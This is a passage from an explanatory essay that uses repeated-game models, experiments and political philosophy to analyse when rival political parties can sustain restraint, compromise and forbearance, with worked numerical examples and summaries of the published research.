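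Elections make this worse because they reward the side that comes out ahead. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment with that result, and winning office is such a gain. A party that cares mostly about its lead has reason to play as a rival even if it knows that partners do better in large populations. It would be wrong to conclude from the evolutionary models that B's hostility will die out because it is inefficient.

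Nowak's remedy is not available either, because a two-party system can't have a thousand players and doesn't try out a new strategy every few rounds. B may keep the same strategy for as long as the same people lead it. But unlike the players in these models, parties can negotiate, explain a move before making it, and predict where a feud is heading. The simulated players find better strategies mostly by chance or imitation, so the models may understate how quickly two parties could agree on a truce that both want.

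The population models fit better inside the parties. A legislature has hundreds of members, and a federal country has dozens of state parties, each with its own rival. A few legislators from both sides who trade favours can form a cluster that grows among defectors, and by the arithmetic above, only about one in 21 of their dealings needs to be with each other. The calculation assumes that members keep what they gain from those dealings, but party leaders who control committee seats, campaign money or nominations can take those gains away.

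## Parties that take turns in power

In the models so far, both parties could defect in every round, but when one party governs alone, usually only that party can. It awards government contracts, fills public posts and, with a large enough majority, can rewrite the election rules. The opposition can't retaliate until it wins office. A governing party that holds back therefore benefits its rival first, and gets a benefit in return only if the rival later governs and holds back too.

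In a simple example, a restrained government keeps 3 points for its own side and leaves the opposition 2, while a government that grabs everything gets 4 and leaves 0. Grabbing everything lowers the combined total from 5 to 4, perhaps because each new government spends its first years undoing the last one's work.

Party A governs now and expects to hold office in each later term with probability q. If both parties always hold back, A averages 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q in each later term. If A grabs now and the truce ends for good, each party grabs whenever it governs, and A averages 4q. Restraint costs A one point today and earns it 2 − 3q in every later term, so it pays if

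1 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](2 − 3q), which is the same as δ ≥ 1 / [3(1 − q)].

| A's chance of governing in each later term | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5/9 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 5/6 |
| 2/3 or more | None |

With two parties, if A expects to win 60 percent of the time, B can expect to win only 40 percent. A then needs a δ of 5/6, while B needs only 5/9. The party that expects to win more often is the first to abandon restraint, and the weaker party's patience can't make up for it. At 70 percent, A averages 2.8 points in open conflict and 2.7 under a truce, so it is in deadlock even though it faces the same payoffs as B in any single term and may bear B no ill will.

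Each round lasts a whole term of office, so δ is lower than it would be if the parties met every month. A party that values next year at 95 percent of this year has a δ of about 0.81 over a four-year term. By the formula, it will hold back only if it expects to govern at most about 59 percent of the time.

These probabilities are each party's own expectations, so they need not sum to 100 percent. After a close election, A and B may each expect to win 60 percent of future elections. At least one of them is wrong, but both now need a δ of 5/6. A party that mistakes one landslide for the start of a long period in power can break a truce that it will want back two elections later.

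Turn-taking also makes A wait longer and give up more to find out whether B is hostile. B cannot defect while it is in opposition, so its good behaviour there is poor evidence of what it would do in office. If A wins half of all elections and holds back until B takes over, A governs for two terms on average, counting the present one, and gives up a point in each before it learns anything.

### Staying in office

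Who governs today often affects A's chance of winning the next election, because incumbents have publicity, money and favours to give out. To include this effect, which the model has so far left out, let ρ be the probability that the governing party stays on for another term. Compared with open conflict, restraint gives a party 1 point less in each term it governs and 2 points more in each term it does not. Added up over all terms, these differences make restraint the better choice for a party in office if δ ≥ 1/(2 − ρ). This threshold is 1/2 if the parties alternate strictly and 2/3, as before, if elections are coin tosses. It rises to 5/6 if governments win re-election 80 percent of the time, even though each party still governs for half of all terms in the long run.

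Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2009), in *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, several groups produce output, and the group in power decides how much each one consumes. More of the fully efficient arrangements are sustainable when power changes hands more often. In the lecture slides *Political Compromise*, Acemoglu (2017) explains that a ruling group likely to lose power next period can expect heavy punishment for taking too much, while an entrenched group can't. He presents this as a challenge to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a "stationary bandit" will rob people less than bandits who come and go.

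Axelrod found that cooperation was easier when the same players would keep meeting. A long relationship between two parties supports restraint, even though one party's long hold on office undermines it. B therefore fares worst against a permanent rival that is nearly always in power.

The evidence from actual governments is indirect. *The Limits of Political Compromise* (Cunha and Ornelas, 2017) cites research by Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson on Sierra Leone, where colonial authorities had largely fixed the number of potential local rulers in the late nineteenth century. Places with more potential rulers did better on several measures of development. In US states, Besley, Persson and Sturm found that weak political competition was strongly associated with policies that hold back growth. Neither result shows that rival politicians were keeping a truce, because competition also lets voters remove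 bad governments, which would produce the same pattern.

### Moving policy toward the rival

The best-known early use of repeated games to study parties in office concerns policy. A standard result, associated with Anthony Downs, is that two parties competing for votes will both adopt the median voter's position. Alberto Alesina argued in 1988 that promises to govern from that position are not believable if politicians care about policy at all. Alesina and Spear (1987) summarise the argument in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*. A candidate gains votes by promising moderation, but once elected, she has an incentive to enact the policy she prefers. Voters foresee this and ignore the promise. If politicians have a last term in office, then in the only equilibrium each party enacts its favourite policy, even if politicians care far more about winning than about policy.

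Both parties dislike the result, since policy then swings from one side to the other at each change of government. Alesina's *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-party System as a Repeated Game* applied the idea to parties that disagree about inflation and unemployment, where the alternation itself creates an economic cycle. In the repeated game, two parties that expect to compete indefinitely can reduce these swings by each staying near the centre for as long as the other does.

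In a simple example, two parties have ideal policies at −1 and 1, each loses the square of the distance between its ideal and the policy in force, and each election is a coin toss. If both always govern from the centre, at 0, each loses 1 per term. If both enact their ideals, each loses nothing in office and 4 out of it, or 2 per term on average. The party in office then does better by governing from the centre if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

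Less patient parties can still reach a smaller deal. With a δ of 1/3, they can't keep policy at the centre, but they can sustain policies at −1/3 and 1/3, two thirds of the way there. In general, the closest they can get is a distance of 1 − 2δ from the centre. Smaller deals are easier to sustain because, as a deal shrinks, the temptation to break it falls faster than the benefit of keeping it. A party that doubts whether a rival would respect a full truce can try a partial one before giving up.

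Acemoglu's slides contain a variant in which voters do the punishing. Party A's ideal policy lies a distance a from the median voter, and party B's lies a shorter distance b on the other side. Voters keep electing A while it governs from the centre, and if it ever strays, they switch to B for good. Since nothing restrains B, it then enacts its own ideal. A stays at the centre if

δ ≥ a² / (a + b)².

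With a = 2 and b = 1, the threshold is 4/9. If B is more extreme, at b = 1.5, the threshold falls to about 1/3, because losing is worse for A. Acemoglu remarks that greater disagreement between parties may therefore help voters get the policies they want, but this holds only when the rival becomes more extreme. If A becomes more extreme instead, at a = 4 with b still at 1, the threshold rises to 0.64. The mechanism also requires voters to abandon A permanently after one lapse, and to keep electing a party they know will govern from one side.

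In Alesina's original model, parties last for ever and their leaders share their goals. Actual leaders retire, so Alesina and Spear model a party as a chain of politicians, each active for two terms, first as a junior figure and then as a possible president. A president in her last term gains nothing from keeping a truce that will benefit only her successors. Her juniors can induce her to keep it by compensating her for the difference between her favourite policy and the party's best one, if they expect their own juniors to do the same for them later. If they stop expecting this, the arrangement collapses at once. Alesina and Spear compare it to paper money, which people accept only because they expect others to accept it.

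A leader of party B who can't run again, or who expects her own party to remove her, may be a worse partner for party A than B's long-term interests suggest, unless ambitious colleagues have something she wants.

### Dividing the gains by strength

A party that expects to govern most of the time might still keep a deal that gives it more. If A has a 70 percent chance of governing in the earlier example, where restraint is worth 5 points in total, the 3–2 split fails because A prefers open conflict. Under a deal that gives A 3.5 points and B 1.5 when A governs, and 2.5 each when B governs, A averages 3.2 points a term, compared with 2.8 in conflict, and B averages 1.8, compared with 1.2. Both will keep this deal if δ is at least 5/7. The binding constraint is now B's, because B gives up 1.5 points whenever it governs and holds back.

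Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998), in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, studied how such divisions work when the parties' strength keeps changing. Two parties divide a fixed pie every term, and the party in power has the final say. The pie doesn't shrink if one party takes it all, so the parties gain from compromise because it makes their shares steadier. For instance, if a party values a share of the pie at its square root, getting half the pie every term is worth about 0.71 a term, while getting all of it half the time is worth an average of only 0.5.

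The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), describes the best divisions that the parties can sustain without outside enforcement. A governing party's share depends on how strong it is now and on whether it has been stronger since it last came to power. When a party reaches a new peak of strength, it is most tempted to take everything, so the other side has to concede more to keep it in the deal. Past strength matters because cutting that larger share as soon as the party weakened would bring back the swings that both parties wanted to avoid.

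A rival that takes more than half may still be cooperating, because a working deal can entitle it to a share that reflects its current or recent strength. A party that treats every unequal split as hostile will end truces that were better for it than the alternative.

Dixit and his co-authors also find that supermajority requirements, which constitutions impose to restrain whoever governs, can produce less compromise. The worked example suggests one way this can happen. At even odds, with no special rule, restraint needs a δ of 2/3. Two possible rules have opposite effects:

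| Rule | A government that grabs gets | The opposition is left with | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supermajority rule | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Rule that mostly limits the government | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| Rule that mostly protects the opposition | 3.75 | 1 | 6/7 |

Any such rule reduces the temptation to grab, but it also protects a party that grabs from its rival's retaliation. If the second effect is larger, restraint becomes harder to sustain. The rule can still be worth keeping, because it limits the loss if the truce collapses. In the last row, each party averages 2.5 points if the truce holds and 2.375 if it collapses. Without the rule, a collapse lowers the average to 2.

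Invernizzi and Ting (2023) reach a related conclusion in *Institutions and political restraint*, using a model in which the majority party gets a chance to change policy each period. Cooperation can be easier to sustain with fewer checks and balances if the informal norms are strict enough. When the best available norms are in place, polarisation makes them easier to uphold, though everyone is worse off. Norms that depend on the minority party's restraint are harder to sustain.

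### Borrowing against the next government

In these examples, grabbing affects only the current term, and the next government starts afresh. Public debt removes that limit, because a government can spend money that its successors will have to repay. Cunha and Ornelas show that debt can reverse the effect of turnover.

In one model, n identical parties each have a 1/n chance of governing in any term. All of them care about households' welfare, but the party in office also gets private benefits from public spending, such as prestige or corrupt income, so it wants to spend more than is good for the country. The parties can agree to spend only the efficient amount. If any party breaks the agreement, every later government overspends.

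Without borrowing, the condition for keeping the agreement has the same form as the one at the start of this section. The incumbent's gain from overspending now must not exceed the discounted future benefit of better policy, minus the private benefits the party gives up in its later terms in office. More parties make the agreement easier to keep, since each suffers from the others' waste more often. If politicians value the private benefits too highly, they won't keep the agreement however often power changes hands.

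If borrowing is unlimited, the first government to break the agreement can run the debt up to the maximum and leave its successors able to do little but service it. A party that expects to return to office soon would damage its own future terms by doing this, while one that expects to be out for a long time would pass most of the loss on to others.

The reversal occurs in the worked example if δ is 0.6 and a government that borrows everything gets 6.5 points at once, leaving nothing for either side later. The government can't choose to take 4 points now and 4 in each later term it governs, because the next government would borrow the rest.

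| | Chance of governing 1/2 | Chance of governing 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of restraint | 6.75 | 6.375 |
| Value of grabbing, no borrowing | 7 | 5.5 |
| Value of grabbing, unlimited borrowing | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Without borrowing, a party that governs a quarter of the time keeps the truce, but one that governs half the time breaks it. Unlimited borrowing reverses these outcomes. Cunha and Ornelas conclude that a country can't combine intense turnover, free borrowing and an efficient compromise. A strict debt ceiling supports restraint where many parties compete, but it can destroy restraint between two parties that each expect to govern every other term, because it removes the prospect of ruin that held them back.

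The most direct evidence that Cunha and Ornelas cite is a study of Italian municipalities by Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano. A national reform relaxed fiscal rules for towns below a population threshold, so the researchers could compare towns just above and just below it. Looser rules led to larger deficits only where political competition was intense enough, as Cunha and Ornelas's model predicts. Cunha and Ornelas also found their own cross-country data consistent with the model, but those are partial correlations, and they leave a thorough test to others. The model also leaves out voters' judgement, because it treats elections as random draws.

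The same lesson applies to anything a government can use up or lock in, such as long contracts, asset sales or lifetime appointments. Party A should worry most about these when B is about to lose office and does not expect to return soon. Even if B has kept its side of the bargain for years, it may then have good reason to defect before it leaves.

### Unequal legal limits

Both parties in the worked example have the same powers when they govern. In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine examine what happens when the law allows one party to go further than the other. They study forbearance, which means not using a legal power to its limit against a rival, and how it breaks down into constitutional hardball. In constitutional hardball, parties seek lasting advantage through lawful moves that exceed unwritten limits.

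They assume that parties obey the constitution as courts interpret it, but that the constitution leaves them lawful ways to tilt elections. The legal limits then determine what each party can expect if both go as far as the law allows. If the limits are about equal, each party can respond to the other's attempt to tilt elections with one that is just as damaging, and this prospect deters both. If the limits are unequal enough, the party with more legal room has little to fear from retaliation.

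Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning each election, and A can still take 4 and leave B nothing. The law now stops B from taking more than 3.25 or leaving A with less than 1.5.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from grabbing once | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average per term under restraint | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average per term in open conflict | 2.75 | 1.625 |
| Lowest δ at which restraint pays | None | 2/9 |

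A defects no matter how patient it is, even though it wins no more elections than B does. B would keep the truce even if it cared little about the future. No threat by B could deter A unless B's legal powers allowed it to push A below 1 point a term. B can't fix this by being more forgiving or by retaliating sooner.

The example also overstates the case for restraint, because it holds each party's chance of winning constant, while the tactics that concern Helmke and her co-authors change that chance. Suppose the parties again have equal powers, but once the truce ends, each government also tilts the election rules enough to win re-election 70 percent of the time. The lowest δ that supports restraint rises from 2/3 to about 0.79, because the first party to defect is also more likely to stay in office and avoid the other party's response.

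Helmke and colleagues argue that unequal limits require some social groups to be more exposed than others to lawful manipulation, and those groups to vote heavily for one party. In the United States, a state can't write a law against the supporters of a named party, but it can draw districts that weaken the votes of people in cities. It can't restrict voting by race or income, but it can bar people with past felony convictions from voting or require photo identification, and these measures affect minorities and poorer voters more. Kroeger explains in the University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* that if race were less closely tied to party, the Republican Party would gain less from such tactics and deterrence would work better.

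On this account, the rules can stay the same while their effect on the parties changes. Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, use the US Senate as an example. Since the 1790s, about half of the population has had only about a fifth of the senators. This inequality gave neither party a steady advantage until rural voters came to favor the Republican Party and urban voters the Democratic Party.

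Helmke and colleagues combined and extended state-level data on gerrymandering and voting rights in the decades after the civil rights era. They found that the two parties' legal opportunities to tilt elections became increasingly unequal and that their strategies diverged. Helmke and Paine add that congressional maps were largely neutral between the parties from the 1970s to the 2000s, which suggests that opportunities alone did not lead parties to tilt elections.

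The parties' conduct matched their opportunities, which fits the model but doesn't establish that failed deterrence was the cause. Over the same decades the parties also moved apart on policy, and their leaders, activists and donors changed. Helmke and colleagues say they do not aim to rule out other mechanisms. Their explanation applies only where parties still obey the constitutional order. They also judged Democrats largely powerless to answer Republican gerrymanders, but they made that judgement before the 2024 election. Legal limits can change too, sometimes because the disadvantaged party rewrites rules it had imposed on itself.

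Helmke and Paine acknowledge that control of the Senate changed hands far more often in the four decades before 2022 than in most of the early and middle twentieth century. If turnover were all that mattered, forbearance should have grown stronger. It did not, which supports their emphasis on law over electoral dominance.

Experiments with politicians give some further support. Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, ran five experiments with about 300 state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. Three varied only whether the respondent's party held the majority. Politicians and the public were about equally willing to entrench their party when given the chance, and the tendency appeared in both parties. If members of both parties would do much the same with the same power, differences in what the parties do may reflect opportunity more than character. However,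 respondents were answering survey scenarios and faced no retaliation from rivals.

Bram also found the tendency strongest among politicians in highly competitive districts. This is compatible with the turn-taking condition, because a legislator with even odds of losing her seat may, like a last-term president, have only a short future to protect, even though a party with even odds of governing has a long one.

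A party that has nothing to fear from its rival may still have a reason to hold back. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, argues that citizens, rather than the opposition, keep governments within the rules, because a government that cancelled an election would face mass resistance. People resist only if they expect enough others to join them. When officials do something lawful but dubious, some citizens protest and others don't, and each side begins to suspect that the other wouldn't defend democracy. Forbearance prevents those suspicions, so it has value even where the opposition could never retaliate. That gives a dominant party a reason for restraint only if it wants citizens to be able to resist it. Ingham points out that an aspiring autocrat has the opposite incentive, and may choose dubious actions because they divide the people who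 could stop him.

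## How sure a party must be that its rival is hostile

Party A seldom knows whether party B would reciprocate restraint, and B's record may not settle the question, so A has to act on a probability. Suppose the two are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma over their electoral maps. A assigns probability p to B being a conditional cooperator that plays tit-for-tat, and probability 1 − p to B redrawing its maps whatever A does. How high must p be for A to leave its own maps alone in the first round?

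### The threshold belief

A compares tit-for-tat with always defecting. Over the whole relationship, A earns:

| | B plays tit-for-tat | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays tit-for-tat** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **A always defects** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

If B reciprocates, A gains R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) by opening with cooperation. If B always defects, A loses P − S in the first round and nothing after that. A should therefore cooperate first if

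p[R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ)] ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

If G is the gain in square brackets and L is the loss P − S, this is the same as p ≥ L/(L + G).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.9, a lasting truce is worth 30 to A, and defecting on a reciprocator is worth 14. Cooperating first therefore gains A 16 if the rival reciprocates and loses it 1 if the rival is hostile, so A should cooperate if the chance that the rival reciprocates is above 1/17, or about 6 percent. Even a party that is 90 percent sure its rival is hostile should cooperate in the first round. In the evolutionary model, tit-for-tat can spread among defectors once reciprocators exceed the same fraction of the population, because the calculation compares the same four totals.

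If the relationship is shorter, with δ = 0.6, a truce is worth 7.5 and defecting on a reciprocator is worth 6.5, so the gain shrinks to 1. The possible loss is still 1, so the threshold rises to 50 percent.

In the third case, δ is 0.9 again but S is −20. Perhaps B would use the seats it gained to win a majority and then rewrite the voting laws, which would hurt A for many elections. The possible loss is now 21 and the gain is still 16, so the threshold is 21/37, or about 57 percent.

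Other combinations give the following thresholds:

| δ | S = 0 | S = −5 | S = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 27% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 14% | 37% |

The length of the relationship and the harm from one betrayal matter as much as the belief about B. Two of A's advisers could agree that B is 80 percent likely to be hostile, give opposite advice, and both be right, if one expects to deal with B for decades and the other expects B to split up after the next election. At δ = 1/2, the gain from a truce disappears and the threshold reaches 100 percent. If δ is below 1/2, A should defect even if it is certain that B reciprocates.

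A can also lower the threshold by starting small. Suppose S is −20, but A first offers a truce in a region where everything is worth a tenth as much. If the rival is a defector, A loses 2.1 points instead of 21, but A still stands to gain nearly as much from a long truce. The threshold therefore falls from 57 percent to about 11 percent.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that there are two kinds of rival, that A chooses between two strategies, and that nobody makes mistakes. Each of these simplifications can change the answer.

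Mistakes raise the threshold because they interrupt truces between parties that both want one, which reduces the gain from cooperating first. They also mean that a single defection no longer identifies a hostile party, so A has to revise its belief a little after each move. B might instead be a rival that keeps a truce for three rounds and breaks it when the most seats are at stake. A would lose more than P − S to such a party, so the rule would make cooperation look too safe.

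Considering only two strategies matters most when the threshold is very low. With δ = 0.9 and S = 0, A could defect in the first round and, if B cooperated, accept one round of retaliation and cooperate from then on. Against tit-for-tat, this strategy earns 5, then 0, then 3 a round, which is worth 29.3, compared with 30 for cooperating from the start. Against an unconditional defector, it earns 10 instead of 9. By this arithmetic, A should open with cooperation only if p is above about 59 percent, rather than 6 percent.

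That plan works only if B forgives the opening defection. If B plays grim trigger, the defection leaves A at least 16 points worse off. If B is a conditional cooperator that also defects first to see how its rival behaves, both parties defect in the first round, and each takes the other's move as proof of hostility.

B also has its own belief about A and its own threshold. With δ = 0.9 and only the two strategies in the rule, the choice between them is a stag hunt, because a lasting truce is worth 30 to each party and exploiting a reciprocator is worth only 14. Two parties that are both willing to keep a truce will fight forever if each thinks there is less than a 6 percent chance that the other is willing. So A also needs to estimate how hostile B thinks A is.

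### Whether people follow the threshold

People who play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money behave roughly as the rule predicts once they have had some practice. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 New York University students each played between 23 and 77 games, with a new partner drawn at random for every game. A player got 50 points for exploiting the partner, 12 for being exploited and 25 if both defected. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the version of the game, and the chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4. The researchers calculated the threshold belief for each version. Below that threshold, always defecting pays better than a cooperative strategy, and they call this range of beliefs the "basin of attraction" of always defecting.

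| Chance of another round | Reward for mutual cooperation | Threshold belief | Players who cooperated in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 32 | No belief is enough | 10% |

Cooperation falls as the threshold rises, except that one pair is out of order. Considering only two strategies, always defecting and tit-for-tat, also looks less drastic here than in theory, because together they account for about 80 percent of what experienced players did.

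The players had to learn this. In their first game, 54 percent cooperated when the threshold was 72 percent, and 37 percent when it was 27 percent. Parties rarely get that much practice, although their leaders may have learned something similar from years of bargaining over other matters.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) supports the same pattern with a larger data set, which pools 157,170 choices that 2,415 people made in 15 sets of experiments. By the seventh game, 56 percent of players cooperated in the first round where the threshold was at most one half, compared with 16 percent elsewhere. Where a truce was possible in theory but the threshold was above one half, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in single-round games.

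The pooled data also show that how much a betrayed player loses matters separately from the length of the game. The grim-trigger condition for lasting cooperation, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), doesn't include S, the betrayed player's payoff, so by that condition alone S should make no difference. In two versions of the game with the same δ of 7/8, and payoffs scaled so that a truce was worth 1 a round and mutual conflict 0, a betrayed player lost a third of a point in the first version and 3.5 points in the second. The threshold belief was about 5 percent in the first version and 35 percent in the second. By the seventh game, 86 percent of players opened with cooperation in the first version and about a third did in the second.

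Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only where the threshold is very low. At a threshold of 35 percent, most players did not cooperate, although cooperation would have been the best choice for everyone if most had. They also find that people carry their experience from one opponent to the next. A player whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation in the next game, even though the new partner was usually someone else. A party may likewise treat a new rival the way it learned to treat the previous one.

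In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) tested whether beliefs guide these choices by asking players in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate. The estimates were mostly accurate, though slightly too pessimistic at the start of games with no known end. Most types of player used a strategy that was the best, or nearly the best, given their beliefs. Players who cooperated in the first round but whose partner defected lowered their estimate by more than 40 percentage points on average.

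Even so, experienced players continued to disagree about how cooperative other people were. Many strategies look the same until somebody defects, so players rarely saw the moves that would have shown who was right. Partisans usually have even less evidence, because they can't watch dozens of similar parties play the same game.

An observer also can't infer the belief behind a defection from the defection itself. In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) analysed an experiment in which 394 students chose complete strategies and stated what they expected others to choose. They point out that two people may both choose always to defect, one because she thinks others pick their strategies at random, and the other because she thinks they will all defect too. If B redraws its maps, A learns that either B is hostile or B's confidence in A is below B's threshold,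 but A can't tell which from the redraw alone.

### When the rival's strategy is known

People can fail to cooperate even when they have no doubt about the rival. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that doubt by having people play against a computer that followed grim trigger, so p in the rule was 1. The instructions explained the strategy, a quiz tested players' understanding of it, and before each round the screen showed what the computer would do next. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, players should have cooperated throughout a game if the chance of another round was above 1/2 and defected throughout if it was below.

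A hundred students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 online workers each played 24 games, in which the chance of another round ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from 10 percent at the lowest chance to 76 percent at the highest. The researchers estimate from earlier experiments that between human partners it would have risen only from 16 to 63 percent, even after 25 games. Knowing the opponent's strategy therefore seems to have helped, but at the highest chance about a quarter of the students still defected, even though cooperating carried no risk and they had a good deal to gain from it.

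Only 2 of the 100 students and 1 of the 149 online workers made the best choice in every round. In a later group of 101 students, who played longer games with up to a 0.85 chance of another round, 3 did. More than half of the people in each group cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. This could only lose them points, because the computer always kept defecting once a player had defected. In the original student group, 78 percent cooperated for a while and then defected in at least one game. Many were apparently trying to guess the last round, although the chance of another round stayed the same however long a game had lasted.

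If B breaks a truce that was working, A may therefore be wrong to conclude that B was hostile all along. B's leaders may have misjudged how long the relationship would last, or thought they could get out just before it ended. In the experiment, players who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking earned more and made fewer pointless attempts to restore cooperation with a computer programmed never to resume it, so a party with competent advisers might do better than the average player. But the players' task was far easier than any a party faces, and the result is evidence that distrust doesn't explain every failed truce.

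### A small chance that the rival reciprocates

In the threshold rule, B is either a reciprocator or a defector and acts accordingly. But a selfish B that knows A is unsure of its type can also act like a reciprocator for as long as that benefits B. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how much difference this can make in a game where both players know the fixed number of rounds. If both players are selfish and each is sure the other is too, they defect in every round.

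Suppose instead that A sees a small chance, q, that B can play only tit-for-tat. If a selfish B defects after A has cooperated, it reveals that it is selfish, because tit-for-tat never defects after cooperation. Both players then know they are in the ordinary selfish game and defect in every remaining round. Defecting early would therefore gain B one round's advantage but lose it all later cooperation, so a selfish B does better by copying tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. A can foresee this, so it cooperates too, even if it thinks B is almost certainly selfish. B stops pretending only near the end, when there is little cooperation left to lose.

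Kreps and his co-authors prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If we exclude equilibria that both players could improve on, then with the standard payoffs and q = 10 percent, defection can occur only in the last 63 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players would cooperate for at least the first 937.

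This guarantee is of little use to parties that negotiate one budget a year, because it doesn't cover the last 63 years of their dealings. But the true limit may be much lower, and the paper calls for further work on it. In one of its examples, A is certain that B plays tit-for-tat and would defect only in the last round, but the formula allows for defection in the last 10.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. According to Duffy and colleagues, players in the experiment knew the probability that their opponent was a tit-for-tat computer, and they cooperated more when that probability was higher.

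The argument can work even if nobody is fooled. Suppose A knows that B is selfish, but B isn't sure that A knows. B still copies tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive A, and A plays along because it benefits from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues show that this kind of doubt can support cooperation until near the end even when it is several layers deep, such as doubt about what B thinks A knows about B. Veteran politicians who know that their rivals are selfish could keep a truce this way.

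The effect of the small doubt depends on what it is about. In a second version of the model, each player sees a small chance that the other simply enjoys mutual cooperation. Both players must have this doubt for it to support cooperation, and even then they can either cooperate until the last few rounds or defect from the start. A suspicion that B reciprocates out of fixed habit has a stronger effect, because it rules out constant defection in a long enough game. By this reasoning, a party gains more from a reputation for always reciprocating than from one for goodwill.

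This model also weakens the case for testing a rival on something small. A party that is hostile whatever happens will fail the test, but a selfish party can pass a long series of small tests and then defect on a large matter. A may still come out ahead because it benefited from the earlier deals. But A needs to know when B's reasons for pretending will run out, for example when B's leader enters a last term or when one decision is worth more than all the later ones together. The model is no use against a party that is in deadlock or committed to fighting, because neither wants the cooperation that pretending would bring.

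### Hobbes and the Foole

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes addressed a version of this problem in *Leviathan* (1651). Under his first law of nature, people must seek peace as far as they have hope of obtaining it, and may use every advantage of war if they can't. The threshold belief is one way to specify how much hope is enough.

In Hobbes's state of nature, trusting the wrong person may mean death, and as S falls without limit, the threshold for cooperating approaches 100 percent. Hobbes therefore held that someone who keeps his side of a bargain first, with no power to compel the other, betrays himself to his enemy. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish whoever breaks an agreement. A working constitutional state already gives political parties part of that remedy. If courts and regular elections limit what B can do with one betrayal, A can rationally cooperate with much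 less confidence in B than people in the state of nature would need. But if B could use its advantage to take over the courts or avoid the next election, A's position is closer to the one Hobbes described.

Hobbes then takes up an objection from a character he calls the Foole, who asks why a person shouldn't break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes's reply covers cases where the other side has already kept its part, or where some power exists to enforce the agreement. He argues that breaking faith is unwise even if it sometimes succeeds, because nobody can survive alone. A man who openly thinks he may break agreements can join a group for mutual defence only if its members misjudge him, and he can't reasonably count on that.

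That reply is strongest when the people who were cheated can choose other partners. In a parliament with six parties, the others can refuse to form a government with one that broke its last coalition agreement. If the legislature has only two parties, B cannot replace A with another partner, so Hobbes's threat of exclusion is mostly empty and A has to fear B's retaliation instead. The reply is also weaker against a Foole who keeps his opinions to himself.

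### Gauthier's conditional disposition

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on a sovereign or on future rounds. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever brings the most utility at the moment of choice, and so defects in any single prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to be similarly disposed, and defects against everyone else. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier concluded that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme, even where another action would bring more utility.

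The conditions concern how well people can recognise each other. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and m the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let e be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator and gets exploited. In all other meetings both sides defect and get P. On average, a constrained maximiser then earns

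P + rm(R − P) − (1 − r)e(P − S),

and a straightforward maximiser earns

P + re(T − P).

The constrained disposition does better if

m/e > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − r)/r] × [(P − S)/(R − P)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − r)/(2r). If half the population is constrained, successful recognition has to be more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio has to exceed 6.5. Below a ratio of 2, the disposition isn't advantageous, however many others share it. A more harmful betrayal raises the requirement here too. With S = −20 and half the population constrained, the ratio has to exceed 12.5.

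Unlike the threshold rule, Gauthier's condition includes evidence about the rival that A can use before it moves. A mostly hostile population is less dangerous to a party that can tell which players are hostile. Parties may be easier to read than individuals, since their members argue in public, their votes are on record and their private discussions leak. But they also change more easily, because a new leader can bring a new disposition.

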